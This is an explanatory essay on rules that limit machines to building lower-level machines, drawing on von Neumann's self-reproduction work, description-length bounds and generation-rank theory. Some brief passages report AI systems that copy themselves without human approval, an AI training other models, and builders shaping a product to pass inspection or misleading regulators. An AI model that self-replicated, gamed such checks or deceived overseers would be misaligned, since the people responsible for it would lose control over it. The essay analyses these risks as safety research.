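# When does a machine count as "lower-level" than the machine that built it?

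## What does the rule say, and what must its scale be able to do?

The descending rule is a proposed safeguard against runaway machine replication. It allows a machine to build other machines only if they are of a lower level than itself. The rule applies to robots that assemble robots and to programs that write or train other programs. It is meant to let machines keep making useful things without making more of their own kind, which would then make more in turn.

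That last possibility worries people because the copies multiply so quickly. If a machine makes one copy of itself a day and every copy does the same, there are more than a billion after thirty days. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016), a set of informal notes, lists natural and artificial cases of runaway copying, including locust plagues, cane toads in Australia and the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet. Many proposed safeguards control supplies. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) favours replicators that depend on broadcast instructions, or on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that replication stops outside the factory. The descending rule instead restricts what a machine may build.

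### An informal rule and its relatives

Morosoph states the rule most plainly in *An Implication of the Zeroth Law of Robotics*, an undated journal entry on the technology site Slashdot. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people, and Morosoph expects people to build war machines that do not follow them. Morosoph says such a robot should not be able to reproduce. If it needs to build robots, they must have "a lower complexity than itself, and carry the same condition". Morosoph would destroy any robot that can build robots and does not carry the rule.

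The reasoning comes from genetics. Robots that build robots will make copying errors, and robots with an error that helps them and their offspring survive will outcompete those without it. The built-in laws can mutate too, so over the generations robots would come to put themselves and their relations above human beings.

This is a short opinion piece, with no definition of complexity, no way to measure it and no argument that a descending line of machines would ever stop. Other researchers share the worry about mutation. Ellery and Eiben, who have been developing a self-replicating machine that would use the Moon's own resources, ask in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* whether designers should prevent such machines from evolving at all. Freitas and Merkle helped to draft guidelines that discourage evolution in self-replicating factories and recommend encrypting a machine's blueprint, so that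 any copying error scrambles it. If it works, such encryption deals with mutation without any need for levels. The case for a descending rule therefore probably needs another reason as well, and the obvious candidate is the number of machines, since faithful copies multiply just as fast as faulty ones.

Morosoph's rule fails without its clause about carrying the same condition. A machine that obeys the rule could otherwise build a lower machine that is free to ignore it, and the lower machine could then build upwards again. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar condition when discussing guarantees that the United States might give about what its AI systems will not help anyone do. System *n* would help to create system *n*+1 only if system *n*+1 also carried the guarantee. Developers already find it difficult to steer one system reliably, and keeping the behaviour in place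 across many generations would presumably be harder. Success would also have a drawback, because the same technique can lock in bad principles as well as good ones.

The closest counterpart with institutional weight is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists and governance experts. Under it, no AI system should be able to copy itself exactly or create new systems "of similar or greater abilities" without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule compares machines by ability, whereas Morosoph's compares them by complexity. The word "similar" also means there must be a margin, so a product slightly below its builder would satisfy Morosoph's rule but not IDAIS's. The IDAIS rule also lets people waive the prohibition case by case, which Morosoph's does not.

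Freitas and Merkle describe a similar arrangement, but for practical reasons. They would confine replicators to controlled factories and have them make simpler products that cannot replicate, such as medical devices for use inside the body. A device that does not have to reproduce can be smaller, more efficient and better suited to its task. The factories may still copy themselves, however, so only the products are lower-level than the machines that built them.

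### Builders, products and the word "lower"

A builder is a machine that makes another machine, called its product. If one lathe turns the parts for a second lathe and a robot arm assembles them, the first lathe and the arm together are the builder, and the second lathe is the product. A product can also be a builder. A line of machines is a sequence in which each machine built the next.

A builder self-replicates when it builds a copy of itself, as yeast does. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) use the working definition that an AI system self-replicates when it autonomously creates a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functionality, on a device it can access. Eleven of the 32 systems they tested did so. The definition depends on what the copy does, so a copy with a trivial change in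 its files would presumably still count.

The descending rule needs "lower than" to be a strict order. This means that nothing is lower than itself, and that if A is lower than B and B is lower than C, then A is lower than C. "Lighter than" is an everyday example, since no suitcase is lighter than itself, and a suitcase lighter than yours is also lighter than any suitcase heavier than yours. *Partial Orders*, a textbook chapter by Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, calls these two properties irreflexivity and transitivity.

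Take either property away and copies can come back. Sitaker describes two types of robot, A and B, where A is good at building B and B is good at building A, though neither is good at building its own type. Sitaker means this as a safeguard, since growth cannot become exponential unless both kinds of building are possible at once. For a rule about levels it is a trap, because the grandchild of an A robot is another A robot. A strict order closes the trap, provided that machines of the same type have the same level:

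1. If A may build B, then B is lower than A.
2. If B may build A, then A is lower than B.
3. By transitivity, A is then lower than A, which irreflexivity rules out.

So at least one of the two building steps must break the rule. A circular ranking, like that of rock, paper and scissors, would allow both steps.

A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. If one phone has the better camera and another the longer battery life, neither is lower overall. Lehman and colleagues give the example of ordering sets by whether one contains another. A shopping list of bread and milk ranks below a list of bread, milk and eggs, but it can't be ranked against a list of bread and eggs because neither contains the other. A product that can't be ranked against its builder is not higher, but it is not lower either, so the descending rule, read literally, forbids it. On a scale with many unranked pairs, the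 rule could forbid a great deal of harmless building.

### A factory machine, a mobile robot and a gripper

In a hypothetical example, a factory machine makes a mobile robot, and the robot makes a simple gripper. The factory machine is a large cell of robot arms on a fixed base. People load its programs and approve each job. The mobile robot has far fewer parts, but it finds its own way around a warehouse and chooses what to fetch next. When an object does not suit its hand, it assembles a new gripper from stock components. The gripper has two fingers and a motor, and it opens and closes on command.

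The gripper builds nothing, so the line ends there. It is arguably not a robot. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for such terms, requires a robot to have a degree of autonomy and classifies a gripper as an end-effector, a device that attaches to a robot. Morosoph's wording covers only the building of robots, so a strict reader could say the rule doesn't apply to the gripper.

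There are four candidate scales for deciding which of two machines is lower:

- Complexity is how much it takes to specify a machine completely, and it is the scale both of Morosoph's rule and of the mathematician John von Neumann's argument about whether a machine can build its equal.
- Reproductive ability is how far a machine's power to build extends, counting what its products can build in their turn.
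- Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks that a machine can carry out.
- Autonomy, in ISO's definition, is the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention.

(One could also assign levels instead of measuring them, as in *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, where each master copy of the building instructions can produce only lower-level copies.)

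The gripper ranks below the mobile robot on all four scales, but whether the mobile robot ranks below the factory machine that built it depends on the scale. The mobile robot is simpler and its power to build does not reach as far, so it ranks below the factory machine on complexity and reproductive ability. It ranks above the factory machine on autonomy because it works all day without anyone's approval. The ranking on capability is unclear, since the factory machine can fit parts together more precisely but the mobile robot can cross a room. An inspector using the complexity scale would therefore release the mobile robot and one using the autonomy scale would stop it, even if both measured correctly.

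Writers on AI safety draw the same distinctions for software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes high capability from high autonomy, because a capable system can analyse a problem and recommend an action without having the authority to carry it out. A system with low autonomy can still do harm if a malicious user exploits it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as traits that developers can limit, and rates systems with all three as the hardest to align or control. If developers can limit each trait separately, a builder can presumably increase each one separately too, so a rule that requires a machine to rank below its builder on one scale leaves it free to rank higher on the others.

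On real production lines, unlike in the running example, it can be hard to decide what the builder is. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 industrial humanoid robots a year. According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, the plant makes Cruzr robots and also uses them to load and carry materials. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that specialised automation and human workers still do much of the precision assembly, and that no humanoid there builds another from start to finish. If the builder is the Cruzr robot, it is helping to make its own kind, but if the builder is the whole plant, each product is far simpler than its builder and there is nothing to object to.

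### Six tests for a scale

A scale has to pass six tests before the descending rule can work as a safeguard.

1. The scale must exclude exact copies. Copying is what produces a billion machines in a month, so a scale that let a copy count as lower than its original would defeat the purpose of the rule. Near copies are more awkward. A humanoid robot of the Liuzhou type contains more than 2,000 screws, according to Sözcü. A copy with one screw fewer is, strictly speaking, a simpler machine, and it may well work (and build) just as well.

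2. It must make every line of machines end. Neither property of a strict order limits how many steps down there are. A line that went on for ever could use up materials, energy or computing power however lowly its later members became, and every generation would be another opportunity for the copying errors that Morosoph feared. The running example ends after two steps, but only because the mobile robot happened to make something that cannot build.

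3. People must be able to measure a product's level before its release. A mobile robot that turns out to be too high on the scale a week after delivery may have built other machines by then. Time is short on a production line. Global Times reports that each robot at Liuzhou goes through more than four hours of whole-machine testing, as a check on quality. At the planned rate of one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 robots would be under test at any moment, and a test of level would have to keep up or slow the plant. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, whether by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof.

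4. The measurement must stay valid as the product changes. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes giving an AI system a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could. It trained a small one from scratch, much less capable than itself, which makes a clean downward step. Conitzer then asked it to improve the small model, and it did so with some success. The small model stayed weak, largely for want of computing power. But Conitzer suggests that a few key improvements in algorithms might be enough for an AI system to train a model more powerful than itself. A physical product can change as well, through new software, new tools or practice.

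5. The scale must resist a builder that wants to pass. A thermometer measures fever well enough until the patient is a child who would like to stay at home and has a hot-water bottle. The builder designs the product, may know how the inspectors will test it, and can shape the product to suit. Deceit is not necessary for this. A builder under instructions to make the most useful machine that passes will tend to find whatever the measurement misses. IDAIS has a separate red line for the deceitful case: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines.

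6. It must cover groups as well as single machines. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes small robots by Amira Abdel-Rahman, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They join ready-made pieces into structures, into copies of themselves or into bigger robots, working together like ants, while a computer program decides which. When several of them assemble a bigger robot, no one of them is its builder, and a rule that compares one builder with one product has nothing to compare. Numbers matter in the other direction too. The factory machine could turn out 10,000 mobile robots, each properly lower than itself, and nobody would have compared the factory machine with all 10,000 at once.

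## Must a machine be more complex than what it builds?

Morosoph's rule ranks machines by complexity. An old argument suggests that machines already obey the rule, because a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. If so, the rule would be unnecessary. Von Neumann set out this argument in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, and then showed how a machine could avoid the limit.

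### Why complexity seems to fall

A machine that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of the product, or nothing would determine what comes out. It must also contain the equipment to read that description and build from it. The builder therefore ought to be more complex than the product. The factory machine in the running example stores full plans for the mobile robot, and it also has the arms and control programs for assembling one. If the same is true of every builder, complexity drops with each generation.

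Living things contradict the idea, which von Neumann found plausible, that a machine must be more complex than what it builds. Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complex organisms from simpler ones. Von Neumann admitted that nobody had clearly formulated the concept of "complication" that the idea relies on. He later called the concept "vague, unscientific, and imperfect", as quoted in McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*.

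That verdict comes from lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949, where he also came closest to defining complication. He described it as "the potentiality to do things" and said it depends on how involved a machine's operations are, not how involved the machine itself is. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes the passage. Yet he went on to state his conclusion as a minimum number of parts. The two passages are consistent if the part count is only a rough stand-in for complication, and he did consider it the crudest possible standard. Still, the two measures can disagree badly, since a crate of ten thousand loose screws has many parts but can't do anything.

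The weak step in the argument is the word "contain". A builder needs a description of its product, but somebody else can supply it.

### Constructor, copier, controller and tape

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float around in large numbers. The instructions for building a machine take the form of a chain of such parts, which works like a punched tape. He then described three devices:

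- The constructor reads a tape that describes any machine and assembles that machine from the floating parts. This is the universal constructor.
- The copier makes a second copy of any tape, without interpreting it.
- The controller switches the other two on in the right order and releases the finished machine.

He called the three together D. Reproduction then goes as follows:

1. Someone writes a tape that describes D and inserts it into D.
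2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape and builds a second D with no tape in it.
3. The controller starts the copier, which copies the tape, and inserts the copy into the second D.
4. The controller releases the second D, which now has everything the first one had.

The machine uses the tape once as instructions and once as a thing to copy, which prevents an endless regress. A tape that described the whole machine, including the tape, would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a further description, and so on. Von Neumann's tape describes only D, and the copier duplicates the tape.

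Neither the constructor nor the copier breaks the degeneration argument alone. The constructor can build something larger than itself, but it then needs a tape that is presumably larger still. The copier needs an original exactly as complex as the copy. Only the combination makes its own equal. (A builder that made the three devices as separate products would raise a further problem, because each is simpler than the whole.)

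A machine can also build one more complex than itself. If the tape describes D together with an extra machine F, D follows it to build D and F joined together, then gives the product a copy of the tape. The product has every part its builder has, plus F. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as a mutation, because a change to the tape alone produces a new working part in the next generation. This is also close to what Morosoph feared. Von Neumann noted that an error in the part of the tape that describes F doesn't affect the machine's ability to reproduce, so its descendants inherit the error.

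McMullin argues that von Neumann wanted to solve the problem of this growth rather than that of copying. On that view, a solution needs a class of machines, from simple to complex, in which construction and mutation can lead from any machine to the others. Von Neumann's design seems to provide such a class, because the same core of constructor, copier and controller can carry any extra machinery and still reproduce.

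Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it may also build equally or more complex ones. In the Illinois lectures, he guessed that the threshold is in the millions of parts for machines made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one could now define it as the length of the shortest description of any self-reproducing machine.

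Either way, the threshold depends on what is in the reservoir. Von Neumann pointed out that one could shorten the parts list to a single item by giving that item enough functions. If the reservoir contains plenty of batteries and robots that are complete except for a battery, then a robot that can push in a battery is already above the threshold. So machines do not automatically follow Morosoph's rule, and people who want to enforce it have to measure complexity.

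### Counting parts

The simplest measure is the number of parts, which an inspector can read off a bill of materials. The mobile robot ranked below the factory machine because it has far fewer parts, but that ranking depends on what counts as a part. Suppose the factory machine has 40,000 mechanical parts and an old control computer, while the robot has 3,000 parts and a modern processor with tens of billions of transistors. The robot is lower if the processor counts as one part, but much higher if every transistor counts.

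Engineers face this problem when they build self-replicating robots, and Kiju Lee, Matt Moses and Gregory Chirikjian developed measures of complexity for these machines. In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) describe a robot that assembles six subsystems into a replica of itself. They measure complexity by counting active elements and the interconnections between them. Because the robot has only six subsystems to put together, most of the difficult work is done before it starts. Their measure of the degree of replication therefore accounts for how complexity is spread among the subsystems and how complex the whole robot is compared with its parts.

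Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, defines the degree of self-replication more simply, as the complexity of the system divided by the complexity of a part. The figure might be in the millions for a bacterium, with amino acids and other small molecules as its parts, and in the tens or hundreds for the robots built so far. If the parts differ widely in complexity, Chirikjian divides by the complexity of the most complicated one, so including a single ready-made microprocessor greatly lowers the figure.

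This formula needs a measure of complexity. Chirikjian offers several: the number of solid pieces, perhaps weighted by their shape, the number of operations or the energy needed to make them, or the length of the computer program that produces them. Adding up the pieces can miss the effect of assembling them, because a transmission can do things that a box of the same gears cannot.

The ratio has a more basic drawback for the descending rule. It measures how much of the work of replication a machine does itself, which depends on what its suppliers deliver. The same robot scores differently when it works from finished modules than when it works from loose parts, so its level would change with its supplies.

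### Description length

Freitas and Merkle put the number of mathematical descriptions of complexity at 30 or more. The one that fits von Neumann's argument best is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of a thing. In symbols, with U as a fixed computer and p as a program for it,

K(x) = the smallest length of any p for which U(p) = x.

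A string of a million ones has a very small K, because a program of a few words can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because there is usually no shorter way to give it than to write it out. K depends on how much one would have to specify, not on the size of the thing. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a 100 kg human body. Listing its atoms one by one would take about 10²⁹ bits, but its chromosomes, which describe the body adequately apart from what the brain has learned, hold just under 10¹⁰ bits.

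With description length it is possible to state exactly how much a builder can add. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, works with grids of cells, each of which keeps updating its state from its neighbours' states by a fixed rule. Von Neumann used such a grid for his most detailed design. In a world like this, the starting state and the rule settle everything that happens later. So if B is the builder, I is its inputs and surroundings, t and s are the time and place at which the product P appears, and the rule is fixed,

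K(P) ≤ K(B) + K(I) + K(t, s) + c.

A product's description length is at most the sum of the description lengths of its builder, the inputs, and the time t and place s at which the product appears, plus a constant. The proof constructs a program that sets up the builder and its inputs, runs the rule forward until time t, and prints whatever is at place s. This program outputs the product, so the shortest program that does so cannot be longer. The constant covers the simulator and the rule.

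Specifying the time usually takes few bits; about 32 are enough to pick out one second in a century. The bound also applies to a whole line of machines, because the simulation can start with the first builder and run through all the generations. The constant is therefore added only once, even over a thousand generations. If the line receives nothing from outside, the most complexity it can gain in a century is those 32 bits, a few more to specify the place, and the constant.

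This is a precise form of the degeneration argument, and it is consistent with the machine that builds D and F. The product has more parts than its builder, but F was on the builder's tape from the start, so the product's description length is hardly any greater than the builder's. Evolution is also consistent with the argument if random mutations and environmental pressures count as inputs. For physical machines, one also has to assume that a computer could in principle simulate the physics.

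### Two short programs

Programs show the bound at work more clearly than robots do. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is the tape. `%r` marks a slot in that text, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The final command fills the slot with the text itself, including its quotation marks, and prints the result. So the program uses the text twice, first as a pattern to follow and then as something to copy. Zhang and colleagues match the pieces of a very similar program to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and tape.

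They trace both to Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1938 result in the theory of computation. The theorem proves that for any computable way of transforming one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. A self-printing program is the case in which the transformed version prints the original program's text.

Builder and product here are the same 41 characters, so their description lengths are equal. Nothing in the bound prevents this.

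The second program prints every finite string of zeros and ones, in order of length, and never stops:

```
n = 2
while True:
    print(bin(n)[3:])
    n = n + 1
```

The program prints every binary string in order, starting with 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000. Given unlimited time and memory, it would eventually print the complete design file of every machine anyone could describe. Most of those strings are far more complex than the program, but the bound still holds because it includes a term for time and place. There are so many strings that the position of any one of them in the list takes about as many bits to write as the string itself. To find a particular design in the list, someone has to supply nearly all of its information.

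### Richer inputs

The bound applies to the builder and its inputs together, so a product can be more complex than the builder alone. If the factory machine has a description length of one billion bits and a customer sends it plans of five billion, the product can be several times as complex as the machine. Von Neumann's constructor is the extreme case, a fixed machine that can build things of any complexity given a long enough tape.

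An inspector could close this gap by counting the plans as part of the builder. That works for a machine in a sealed room, but a builder with an internet connection would then be ranked as if it contained everything it could download. Almost any product would rank below it, so the rule would permit almost anything.

Description length is an unreliable way to rank a builder and its product when their values are close. It depends on the programming language, though changing the language shifts every value by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that translates between the two languages. Suppose the mobile robot's description is 2,000 bits shorter than the factory machine's in one language. An interpreter can easily be longer than that, so the order might reverse in another language. The inspectors could require a single language, but their ranking of close cases would then depend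 on the language as much as on the machines.

### Why nobody can certify that the builder is higher

To show that a product is simpler than its builder, an inspector must establish that the product has a short description and that the builder does not. The first is often easy. If the gripper's plans compress to a file of 200 kilobytes, its description length is at most 200 kilobytes plus the length of the program that unpacks it.

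For the second, the inspector would have to rule out every shorter program that might output the builder's description. Trying them all doesn't work, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Mathematical proof is limited too. By a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, which Doubrovinski applies to self-reproducing machines, any fixed and consistent system of proof has a limit beyond which it cannot prove how long any particular string's shortest description must be.

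Suppose a system could prove, for arbitrarily large numbers, that some string has a description length greater than that number. Then one could write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a description length of more than a billion bits, and prints that string. The program is a description of the string and needs only a few thousand bits, which contradicts the proof.

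There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves. A file of fresh coin tosses is therefore almost certain to be complex. But this counting argument gives an inspector confidence only about noise, which isn't useful because a builder could store a few gigabytes of noise and become much more complex without becoming able to do anything new.

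### Search and the length of a proof

Suppose we add a test to the program that lists every string. The new program reads each string as the design of a machine, simulates the machine, and stops at the first one that passes the test, which could be a difficult engineering examination. This program is still short, but the machine it finds may be extremely powerful. The machine's design has a small description length, because the search program is itself a short description of it. A very powerful machine could therefore count as simple, and so as lower-level than a fairly ordinary builder.

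An exhaustive search of this kind would usually outlast the universe. But description length doesn't measure running time, and better search methods can be faster without needing much longer descriptions.

Doubrovinski runs into this weakness while trying to define how an object that reproduces itself differs from one that its surroundings merely copy. The definition distinguishes an object's code from its machine by the effects of changing each. Offspring inherit alterations to the code but not damage to the machine, because their machinery is built from the code. Interfering is necessary because a machine rebuilt from code and one copied directly can leave identical records in an ordinary run. A true self-reproducer must also multiply without limit, its machine must be decodable from its code, and the code must stop multiplying when the machine is removed.

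Doubrovinski first considers measuring how much of the work such an object does itself by the description length, given the grid's rule, of the simplest machinery that could replace its own. If a short program could find working machinery by testing candidates, that program would count as a short description, and even von Neumann's elaborate design would score close to zero. Such a program may not exist, because a finite test can't distinguish a machine that copies for ever from one that copies for a long time and then fails.

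Doubrovinski instead proposes measuring the length of a proof. The proof must be the shortest one, in a fixed formal theory such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that some machinery could replace the object's own and keep producing copies without limit. A simulation can show that there are a thousand copies by a certain time, but not that the number of copies will eventually exceed any given number, so the proof has to contain a general reason why the machinery works. Finding the proof by computer search doesn't make it any shorter.

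With this change, a search no longer makes a difficult design look trivial. Lower limits also become provable, at least in principle. One can confirm that no proof has fewer than a thousand symbols by checking every shorter text, though this would rarely be practical because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length.

The new measure depends heavily on the chosen theory. Changing the programming language changes description length by only a bounded amount, but a stronger theory can shorten some proofs enormously. Doubrovinski leaves open whether the difference between large and small scores would remain under a different theory. Von Neumann's design is expected to score high, but confirming this requires working through the concrete rules of the grid.

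A regulator would object instead that the measure applies only to self-reproducers, so the gripper has no score and cannot rank below the mobile robot. A low score also doesn't show that a machine is safe. In one of Doubrovinski's examples, a single catalyst cell sits beside a long string of code. The grid's rule copies the code whenever a catalyst is next to it and puts a new catalyst beside each copy. The object does almost none of this work itself, so it scores low, but it multiplies without limit.

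### Does simpler mean safer?

Freitas and Merkle note that many known replicators can be described in less than a megabit, about the size of a small photograph. In 1961 the engineer Marcel Golay estimated that a machine that could take parts from bins and assemble a copy of itself would need about 1,500 bits of built-in structure. A pair of Lionel Penrose's interlocking blocks, which can link in a pattern that further blocks then repeat, takes only 364 bits to describe. Even a useful self-replicating system need not be very complicated. According to Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*, one proposed design would be less complex than a Pentium IV, a processor for ordinary desktop computers.

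A rule that treated every machine below some minimum complexity as harmless would miss trivial replicators, which can fill a grid just as thoroughly as elaborate ones. McMullin recounts how theorists tried to draw a similar line for their own purposes, to separate serious self-reproduction from the trivial kind. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's work, gave the example of a grid in which any cell next to a "1" becomes a "1". To exclude such cases, he required a self-reproducing machine to be a general-purpose computer as well. In 1973 Gabor Herman met that requirement with a design that spreads like a crystal and has a computer attached. Christopher Langton then proposed that the machine must copy and decode its description as separate steps, but his own very simple looping pattern does both, and McMullin thinks it is still trivial.

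One good reason to expect simple machines to be safer is that a simple replicator may depend on parts, such as motors and processors, that people can stop supplying. Chirikjian observes that more complex systems can generally work from simpler parts, or even from raw materials, while simple ones need others to do more of the work beforehand. Chirikjian recommends building in such a dependence for safety, and Freitas and Merkle similarly favour making replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin".

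But then the machine is safe because the parts it needs are scarce. The Morris worm was far smaller than the operating systems it ran on, and it spread because it needed only other people's computers, which were already plentiful. Its low complexity would not have been a reason to release it. An inspector would learn more by asking what a machine can build from the things around it. That question is closer to reproductive ability, which generation rank measures.

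Von Neumann's other sense of complication, the potentiality to do things, would tie simplicity to safety much more closely. In this sense, the gripper is simple because it can only open and close, however many screws it contains. But the inspector would then have to test what each machine can do, and could no longer judge its simplicity by the length of its plans.

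## Can machines be ranked by what they are able to build?

Since the descending rule is meant to prevent runaway building, it seems natural to rank machines by their ability to build. *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011) presents generation theory, which ranks machines this way. Unlike a regulator, the researchers' group at the University of Michigan wanted robots in space to keep reproducing. Each kilogram of payload needs about eighty more at launch, according to *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008). It would be cheaper to send a few robots that could build the rest of a colony from local materials, provided their descendants did not lose the ability to build.

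### Machines, resources and generation rank

A machine in this theory can be a robot, a bacterium or a piece of code. It works on a resource, such as a tray of parts, and the outcome may or may not be another machine. Menezes and Kabamba define a generation system as four things:

- U is the set of everything involved, including the outcomes of failed attempts to build.
- M is the set of machines in U.
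- R is the set of resources in U. A machine can also be a resource, if another machine uses it as a part.
- G is a function that takes a machine and a resource and gives the outcome.

y = G(x, r) means machine x, working on resource r, produces y. If y is the same as x, then x has replicated.

M₀ is the set of all the machines, and Mᵢ₊₁ is the set of machines that can build some machine in Mᵢ. M₁ therefore contains the machines that can build a machine, M₂ contains those that can build a machine that can build a machine, and so on. Each set is a subset of the one before.

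A machine has generation rank i if it is in Mᵢ but not in Mᵢ₊₁. The rank is the number of further generations in the longest line of machines it can start. Some machines may be in every set, and these have "full" generation rank. Menezes and Kabamba give them the number at which the sets stop shrinking, which is the smallest ρ for which Mρ and Mρ₊₁ are the same. With a finite number of machines, the sets always stop shrinking.

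The running example needs two more machines to show all of this. One is a workshop that can build a factory machine or another workshop. The other is a depot, a storehouse with a robot crane, which can bolt together a workshop from a kit but cannot make another depot. The factory machine can now make grippers as well as mobile robots.

| Machine | What it can build | Generation rank |
|---|---|---|
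| Depot | Workshop | 3 (full) |
| Workshop | Workshop, factory machine | 3 (full) |
| Factory machine | Mobile robot, gripper | 2 |
| Mobile robot | Gripper | 1 |
| Gripper | Nothing | 0 |

The ranks come from removing one layer at a time:

1. M₀ contains all five machines.
2. M₁ leaves out the gripper, which builds nothing.
3. M₂ also leaves out the mobile robot, because it can build only the gripper and the gripper is not in M₁.
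4. M₃ also leaves out the factory machine, because neither of its products is in M₂.
5. M₄ is the same as M₃. The depot and the workshop can both build a workshop, so neither ever drops out.

### Why rank falls

Kabamba and colleagues proved that, in most cases, a machine ranks lower than the machine that built it, and no later descendant can regain the lost rank. This follows from the definition. Suppose the factory machine, which has rank 2, could build another machine of rank 2. That product would be in M₂, so the factory machine would be in M₃ and its rank would be at least 3. The product must therefore rank lower. The drop can be more than one step, as when the factory machine builds a gripper.

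They also proved that a machine can avoid this decline if and only if its rank meets a threshold, the number at which the sets stop shrinking, which is 3 in the example. From this they derived a minimum length for the machine's description, which makes von Neumann's complexity threshold calculable. A machine that meets the threshold can also build lower-ranked machines. For example, the workshop can build a factory machine, and that branch of its descendants will then die out.

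With finitely many types of machine, a line can continue for ever only by returning to an earlier type. A machine therefore has full rank exactly when it belongs to a loop or can start a line that leads into one. The depot cannot copy itself, but it has full rank because it can start a line that leads into a loop. Sitaker's robots A and B, which are good at building each other, have full rank because they form a loop.

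Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, gives examples from calculus in which functions are machines and each builds its derivative. Then t³ builds 3t², which builds 6t, which builds 6, which builds 0, while eᵗ builds itself. If zero does not count as a machine, a polynomial's rank is its degree, so t³ has rank 3. Gitik does count zero, which is a self-replicator because it is its own derivative. Every polynomial leads to zero, so every polynomial then has full rank. Ranks can thus depend on what counts as a machine. Gitik's version of the theory also lets groups of machines build groups.

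### The arm that lost its aim

Kabamba and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated two-joint robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm assembles another arm from components, placing them with some error. It reproduces successfully if every component is within an allowed distance of its correct position. Because of the way the arm moves, errors can grow from one generation to the next until an arm fails to reproduce.

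Suppose, for example, that the tolerance is 1 mm, the first arm builds the second with an error of 0.1 mm, and the error then doubles with each generation. The next three arms have errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 mm, and the sixth arm fails because its error would be 1.6 mm. The first arm can start a line of four working generations, so it has rank 4. The second has rank 3, and the last working arm has rank 0, although all five are built to the same plan and look much alike.

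If each arm senses where a component has gone and uses feedback to adjust its position, errors no longer build up and reproduction can continue. The thresholds Kabamba and colleagues calculated agreed with their simulation both with and without this error correction.

Real hardware can correct errors too. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes self-replicating blocks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A set of rules, which Levine calls surprisingly small, detects and removes wrongly attached blocks, so that correct structures can multiply exponentially even in random surroundings.

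This matters to a regulator because better sensing might be the only difference between a machine of rank 4 and one whose line of descendants never ends. In the simulated arm, only the copying errors that worried Morosoph end the line, so an engineer who makes the arm more reliable also removes the limit on its reproduction.

### What remains of the rule

If the descending rule used generation rank as its scale, most builders, such as the factory machine and the mobile robot, would satisfy it automatically, since anything they can build ranks lower than they do. The rule would restrict only machines of full rank, which could not build others of full rank. The workshop could make factory machines but not workshops, and the depot could make nothing.

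This rule is close to a ban on full-rank machines. Such a ban would have to refer to membership of every generation set rather than to a machine's number, because full-rank machines have a finite number (3 in the example). The rule is more lenient than a ban because it lets the workshop exist as long as it builds only downwards. But the workshop could still build another workshop, and only its obedience would prevent that. A regulator who does not want to depend on obedience has to remove the ability. The workshop would then no longer have full rank, so enforcing the rule this way amounts to a ban.

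Rank handles near copies better than complexity does. If a humanoid robot with one screw fewer than its builder can still build everything its builder can, it has the same rank, so the rule forbids building it.

The cost is that someone has to find out what every machine can build.

### Filling in the table

The calculation is easy for a computer. Menezes and Kabamba draw up a table with a row and a column for each machine, and put a 1 wherever the machine in the row can build the machine in the column. They delete every machine whose row contains only zeros, and repeat with the smaller table until no such rows remain. The machines that are left have full rank. A table of a thousand machines would take at most a thousand rounds.

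In their main example, a single table entry changes both the rank of one robot and the threshold. The example is a LEGO robot by Suthakorn, Kwon and Chirikjian that assembles a copy of itself at several work stations. The table covers nine "machines", including the stations and some half-finished assemblies. Menezes and Kabamba calculate that the plain robot has full rank, with a threshold of 3, and that the robot with a gripper attached has rank 2. However, their list of building steps includes one missing from the table, in which the robot with the gripper produces the plain robot. With that entry restored, both robots have full rank and the threshold is 2.

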